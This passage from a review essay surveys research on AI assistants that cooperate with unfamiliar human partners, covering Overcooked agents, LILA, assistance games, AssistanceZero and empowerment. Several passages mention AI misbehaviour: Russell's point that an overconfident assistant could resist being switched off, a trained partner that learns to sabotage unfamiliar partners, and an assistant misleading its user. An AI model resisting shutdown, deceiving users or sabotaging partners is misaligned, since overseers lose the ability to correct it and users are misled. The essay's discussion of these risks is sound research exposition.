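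Independent training runs may also produce partners with much the same habits, or with differences that don't matter. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this by rewarding each new partner for scoring well with itself and badly with the earlier ones. A partner trained this way could learn to recognise unfamiliar partners and sabotage the game, so they started some games from positions reached through a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar play. The partner then couldn't tell from the situation whether it should cooperate. An agent trained with the resulting set of partners scored above human level when it played Overcooked with real users.

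### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

All of these agents learned to play in particular kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts. Such an agent couldn't rely on a memorised route, so it might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, closer to those that people use.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the idea with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Their agent trained only by self-play, but on a huge variety of layouts. They tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T agents, which had also trained there, but participants rated it the better partner and it collided with them less often. When the researchers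 paired agents with each other in 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero.

LILA already varies its tasks by placing the fruit differently in each game, but the grid and the rules stay the same. In Experiment 2, this variety was not enough to get rid of the habitual first move.

Even highly varied environments do not fully remove such habits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two agents earn a reward only if they meet at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many goal positions did well with new positions but scored much lower with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

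According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group had tried to combine the two kinds of variety but couldn't get good results with standard models. Zhang's group added a second training task, in which the agent also has to predict the next state of the game. It can do this well only if it anticipates what its partner will do. They tested the agent in Overcooked with 73 people, who each played one game with each of six kinds of agent. Theirs had the highest average score, in kitchens it had not trained in, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. They did not compare it with E3T.

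Shah's prediction has therefore held up for agents that train with one partner in one setting. The later work shows that the limit comes from narrow training rather than from artificial partners, because its best agents learned to cooperate with strangers without any human data.

### Known goals and hidden ones

In most of these studies, however, the goal is known in advance. An Overcooked agent has to predict whether its partner will go left or right, but not whether the partner wants soup. Strouse and colleagues state that their method needs "a known and fixed reward function" and is not designed to infer human preferences in general. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent's memory tracked its partner's skill but not the partner's specific intentions. An assistant like LILA has to cope with unfamiliar habits and infer the goal at the same time. Each makes the other harder, because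 a step to the left could mean the person wants lemons or could just be how they like to start.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is the Overcooked study closest to LILA's problem. In one of its kitchens, players can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more. All the partners in a fictitious co-play population learned to make onion soup. When the agent trained with them met a partner who wanted to make tomato soup, it put onions in the pot and spoiled the soup. This mistake is much like that of the assistant that collects plums for someone who wants lemons.

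Yu and colleagues gave their training partners hidden preferences by attaching random rewards to events such as picking up a tomato. With a scripted partner that used only tomatoes, their agent scored 278 points, while agents trained with three other methods scored between 16 and 23. In games with human volunteers, only their agent added tomatoes to a pot that a person had started filling with them, and it put the wrong ingredient in such pots about half as often as the others.

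The partner's preference is hidden in their setup too, but unlike in LILA, the agent's own objective is the ordinary game score, so it accommodates the preference only where doing so produces more soup. A designer must also list in advance the kinds of events a partner might care about.

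## How far is this a way of learning human values?

LILA's assistant can pursue only the goals that its designers put into training, a limit much like the one in Yu and colleagues' method. But LILA has no separate stage for working out what the person wants, unlike the older idea of value learning, and many researchers consider this an advantage.

### Learning the goal first, or while helping

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan that people working on AI alignment once considered. The plan was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximise that function. The essay presents assistance games as a response to the problems with this plan.

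Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained the argument on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. In what he calls reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants and another acts on the estimate. In assistance, a single module does both, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later.

In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A robot with two separate modules can't form this plan, because the planning module can't choose to ask Alice a question.

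Combining the modules also keeps the questions relevant. A household robot that only had to estimate Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if aliens landed, since the answer is part of her preferences. An assistive robot would ask only if the answer could affect something it was likely to do. It can also learn while it works. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Shah and colleagues considered alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting, and concluded that this doesn't bring the same benefits.

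LILA belongs to the second design. One network turns the assistant's observations into scores for its five actions, and no part of it outputs a reward function. In Experiment 2, the assistant waits to collect fruit until the principal has revealed the goal, and in Experiment 3 it asks when it doesn't know. But the fruit game has no equivalent of the pie crust, because every pick-up gains a point under one goal and loses a point under the other. While the assistant is unsure, the only useful thing it can do is move to a good position.

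Shah welcomed LILA in the Alignment Newsletter because he expects that we will eventually want an agent that treats "all of its sensory data as evidence" about what a human wants, without a special channel for rewards or kind of data called demonstrations. LILA's assistant works this way, but its training determines what it can treat as evidence and which goals it can infer.

### How much can the person tell the assistant?

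Woodward and colleagues write that their agents learn tasks from people "without an explicitly-provided reward function or demonstrations." The person who plays with the assistant provides neither, but the designers wrote the reward for every training task. The person supplies only the target class, so they can give the assistant at most one bit of information about what they want.

Suppose that somebody adds oranges to the game. Woodward and colleagues did not test this, but the invented probabilities from the earlier Bayesian example show what could go wrong. The principal starts next to a lemon and doesn't step towards it, which has probability 0.1 if it wants lemons and 0.8 if it wants something else. As in that example, a learner that knows only about lemons and plums expects to gain 0.78 points by taking a plum. If oranges are equally likely to be the target, the correct probability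 for plums is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8} \approx 0.47,$$

and taking a plum loses 0.06 points on average. The assistant should wait, but a two-goal learner would go for the plums. The real network might do something else again, because it has never seen an orange.

A learner that considers only two goals, lemons or plums, can't learn that a person wants some of each. If the person goes for a lemon and then a plum, the second action cancels the evidence from the first and the learner returns to even odds, even though the two actions together suggest that the person wants both. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a goal that starts at zero. The designers could add mixed goals to the training tasks, but they would have to think of them first and write a reward for each.

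The assistant's understanding of signals is similarly limited because, as Woodward and colleagues acknowledge, it can learn only from behaviours that emerged during training. A person might circle a plum to draw attention to it, but the assistant would not understand this unless the trained principals had done something similar. Woodward and colleagues suggest that online meta-learning, in which an agent keeps adapting as it meets new tasks, might help.

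"Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist" also did not test whether a person could correct or stop the assistant. The closest evidence comes from the 12% of games in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. By the earlier estimate, people in those games collected nearly as much of the right fruit as they would have alone. The assistant therefore had evidence against its choice, at least when the person was in view, but it never switched to the right fruit.

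In theory, an agent in an assistance game should let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that the agent is doing something wrong. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, an account of the work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, points out that the agent can still resist being switched off if it starts with the wrong assumptions and mistakenly concludes that it already knows the person's preferences perfectly. An assistant that is sure its user wants plums when the user wants oranges makes a harmless version of this mistake.

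### Does the network keep track of its uncertainty?

Shah later became less keen on assistance games as a research direction, although he still thinks AI systems should reason the way they describe. His doubt is about deep learning, in which training searches for a network that performs well on the training tasks, and the network it finds is the intelligent part of the system. For the safety argument to apply, that network would have to remain uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by observing them. But training selects only for behaviour, and of the many networks that could behave equally well on the training tasks, only some would reason this way. Shah would find assistance games more promising if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search.

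A high score in LILA may not show how the assistant infers the principal's goal. The assistant might estimate how likely each fruit is to be the goal and update that estimate after every move. Or it might have learned a shortcut, such as collecting whichever kind of fruit the principal first approaches until the game ends. The two methods could score almost the same in a ten-step game with a competent principal. But if the principal's first move was a mistake, only an assistant using the first method would update its estimate and switch fruit.

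Nobody has examined the assistant's memory to find out which it does. The test would be fairly easy, because the memory in Experiments 1 to 3 has only 50 units. Researchers could check whether they can read the probability of each goal from those units, as Mikulik and colleagues did for simpler agents, and whether changing the units changes which fruit the assistant collects.

### AssistanceZero: predicting the goal and planning with it

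Other researchers still work on assistance games, and one of their systems represents the uncertainty explicitly. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, identifying one of $10^{400}$ equally likely houses would take about 1,330 bits, compared with one bit in LILA. They count LILA among earlier small-scale work with "unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones."

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. This requires information about what happens after each move and what reward it brings. An assistant lacks this information because the human's next action and the reward both depend on the human's hidden goal.

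AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with four outputs. As in AlphaZero, the first two suggest actions and estimate the reward still to come. The third gives the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and the fourth predicts the human's next action. After each batch of training games, the network learns from the true goals and the human model's actual actions. In LILA, by contrast, the assistant's network learns only from the joint reward.

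The search uses these predictions to compare plans. A correct change to the building scores 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the network gives probability $p$ that a stone block belongs in an empty position, placing one there scores $2p - 1$ on average, which is worth doing when $p$ is above one half. This is the same calculation as for the fruit, repeated over 1,100 positions. The search also covers the human's likely next moves, so a plan can depend on what the human does. AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can have an explicit model of the goal without following Shah's first design, as long as it plans while still uncertain about the goal.

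Some useful work requires little knowledge of the goal. After watching a person outline the foundation, the assistant can dig it out, much as Shah's robot makes the pie crust before it knows which filling the person wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues also looked for a realistic model of the human. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight human models. Those trained only to earn reward, as LILA's principal was, predicted people's actions badly and built far faster than people do. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitating the recordings.

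"Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist" then compared the assistant with one trained by imitation in two stages, similar to the early training of a chatbot. The table combines results from simulation and a study with people.

| Assistant | Building actions by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by people, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | – | – |
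| Imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

In the study, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of the three assistants, in random order. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. Woodward and colleagues did not test this kind of correction.

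The comparison with imitation may overstate AssistanceZero's advantage, because the final stage of the imitation training used only about nine sessions with a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because RLHF was hard to apply to their game. The designers still wrote the reward rule. The assistant can learn about almost any arrangement of blocks, but it cannot represent a person's preference for building part of the structure, such as the roof, herself.

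AssistanceZero partly addresses Shah's doubt, because it has an explicit estimate of the goal that researchers can inspect and uses the kind of search he found more promising. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, it did just as well, building 27.3% of the house in that test, compared with 27.0% with search. Nothing guarantees that the network uses its estimate of the goal to choose actions when it runs without search, so Shah's doubt still applies in that case.

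Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the approach to large language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, a second would be the assistant, and a third would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. An assistant that misled the user would gain nothing, because the judge would know the real task. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. LILA's third experiment gives some support to this last point, because question-asking emerged there from a shared reward alone. But the proposal changes what training rewards, so it does not directly address Shah's doubt about what the network learns from that reward.

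### What can theory guarantee?

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, whose analysis of repeated assistance games dates from July 2026, measure success by assistance regret. Over $T$ rounds, each with its own goal $\theta^{(t)}$, it compares the players' total reward with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

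Here $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's. Even a small game with ten goals and ten actions for each player has $10^{20}$ pairs of policies, too many to search exhaustively.

An assistant's policy works like a menu that lists one response to each human action, and the human picks the entry that best serves the current goal. A new entry adds less when the menu already has good ones. This property, called submodularity, makes the search manageable because efficient algorithms are known for problems that have it. These algorithms guarantee a share of $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value, which gives the 63% limit.

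With $\alpha$ set to that share, the regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies.

These guarantees do not carry over directly to LILA. The assistant in this theory sees the reward after every round, whereas LILA's assistant sees none during a game. The theory also lets the goals change from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed in advance and can't depend on what the assistant does. People's preferences, though, often depend on how an assistant has treated them.

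### Helping without inferring a goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, in *AvE* (2020), proposed a rival approach that doesn't require a list of possible goals. They train an assistant to increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, which they call empowerment. In one of their examples, a robot can open any of four doors for a person. If the robot infers goals, it concludes, wrongly, that the person wants door B. If it increases empowerment, it opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

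Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made this practical in more complex environments, including Overcooked. They measure the mutual information between the human's current action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

If a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors, this quantity is one bit when the doors lead to different rooms and zero when they lead to the same room. The assistant tries to keep the total high over time, so that the person's choices continue to affect what happens.

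Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, increasing this quantity raises a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof assumes that the person could have almost any goal, with rewards spread evenly over all possible states. This assumption keeps the assistant from leaving out a goal, but also gives weight to many outcomes that hardly anyone would want.

In the fruit game, an empowering assistant would have no trouble with oranges or with a person who wants some of each. But every fruit it collected would be one the person could no longer choose to take or leave, so it would probably collect none, and the person would score no more than they do without help.

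The approach suits tasks in which some steps are obvious and others need a decision. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. It uses a model's uncertainty to find the points where a person has a real choice to make, and trains the assistant to do the predictable work that leads up to them. Similarly, Shah's robot makes the crust and leaves the choice of filling to Alice. But the robot asks Alice so that it can finish the pie, whereas an assistant trained only to empower her has no reason to learn which choices she would happily leave to it.
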